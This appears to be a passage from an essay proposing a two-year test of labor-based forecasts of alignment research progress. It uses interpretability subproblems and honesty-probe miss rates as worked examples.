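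These opinions are about alignment as a whole, and most have no date by which anyone could check them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a more useful comment about one subproblem. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into the area than he had hoped. If he is right about both, a forecast based on labor would have been too pessimistic about that subproblem. A survey of tractability would be much more informative if it asked researchers how both progress and effort compared with what they had expected or hoped for, and how likely they thought a specific result was.

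### A test of labor-based forecasts

Past forecasts provide little evidence on whether the amount of research labor can predict results. In 2022, McAleese forecast how many researchers there would be, but not what they would achieve. Davidson used researcher-years to forecast AGI, but his forecast extends to 2036 and can't be fully checked until then. Testing labor-based forecasts on alignment subproblems could give an answer in two years.

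The organizers would first need a list of subproblems that they hadn't chosen because of recent success on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides one, written by researchers from more than a dozen organizations. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* provides another, with a short definition and a number of papers for each area. The organizers could draw 20 subproblems at random from lists like these.

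Some subproblems would have no agreed measure of progress. Shallow Review includes an area on whether any simple structure underlies the beliefs of all well-trained models, and it is hard to say what would count as a partial answer. Dropping these subproblems would leave mostly ones on which progress is easy to see. The organizers could keep them and forecast whether at least two independent groups will be using the same test in two years.

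Next, the organizers would freeze the effort counts by publishing the names, search terms, assumed hours and treatment of AI labor behind each estimate. Otherwise they might be tempted to count extra person-years for the subproblems that turned out well. At the end of the two years, someone else should count the new effort using the same rules.

Each labor-based forecast should cover several levels of future effort, such as half the current staff, the same number and double. The organizers could then score it twice, once using the expected effort and once using the actual effort. That would separate a bad guess about budgets from a bad model of research, which OpenAI's four-year goal mixed together.

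The simple trend would extend the percentage improvement of the past two years without accounting for labor. Suppose a subproblem has a stock of 100 person-years, 60 of them from the past two years, and misses fell from 50 to 20 percent over those two years. The trend predicts 8 percent after another two years. These figures imply an r of 1, so the labor model predicts 12.5 percent if the staff stays the same, 15 percent if it halves and 9 percent if it doubles.

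The two methods' forecasts differ most when staffing changes sharply. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from reverse-engineering, which should help test them. If labor matters as assumed in the model, reverse-engineering should fall behind its trend and monitoring should do comparatively well. Comparing the two fields also helps separate the effect of labor from that of a general improvement in AI tools, which would probably speed up both.

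The organizers could score the yes-or-no forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the miss rates by the ratio of the forecast to the result. A simpler check is to count how often the labor forecast is closer to the result than the trend is. With 20 subproblems, it would have to be closer on at least 15 for the difference to be statistically significant. A method that is closer 80 percent of the time would have about an 80 percent chance of reaching 15. With 50 subproblems, the test could detect a method that is closer about 70 percent of the time. Shared causes would weaken both tests, so 50 subproblems would be better if funding is available.

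Human forecasters should take part as well, since a model that beats a simple trend could still do worse than people who know the field. The organizers could put the same questions on a forecasting platform and show the effort counts to only half the forecasters. If that half did no better than the other half, funders would have little reason to pay for the counting.

For honesty probes, the central labor model with α at 0.5 gives a 33 percent chance of reaching the first target by the end of 2028. The miss rate on Llama-like models is a sharper test of the model. Misses fell from 68 to 53 percent in 2026, and the same proportional decline each year would bring them to 32 percent by the end of 2028. The labor model, using the r of 0.33 that fits the same results, predicts 41 percent. The stock of effort more than doubled in 2026 but will take nearly two years to double again, so the model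 predicts roughly the same proportional decline over the next two years as in 2026 alone. A test with 1,000 correctly labeled lies would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to tell which forecast came closer.
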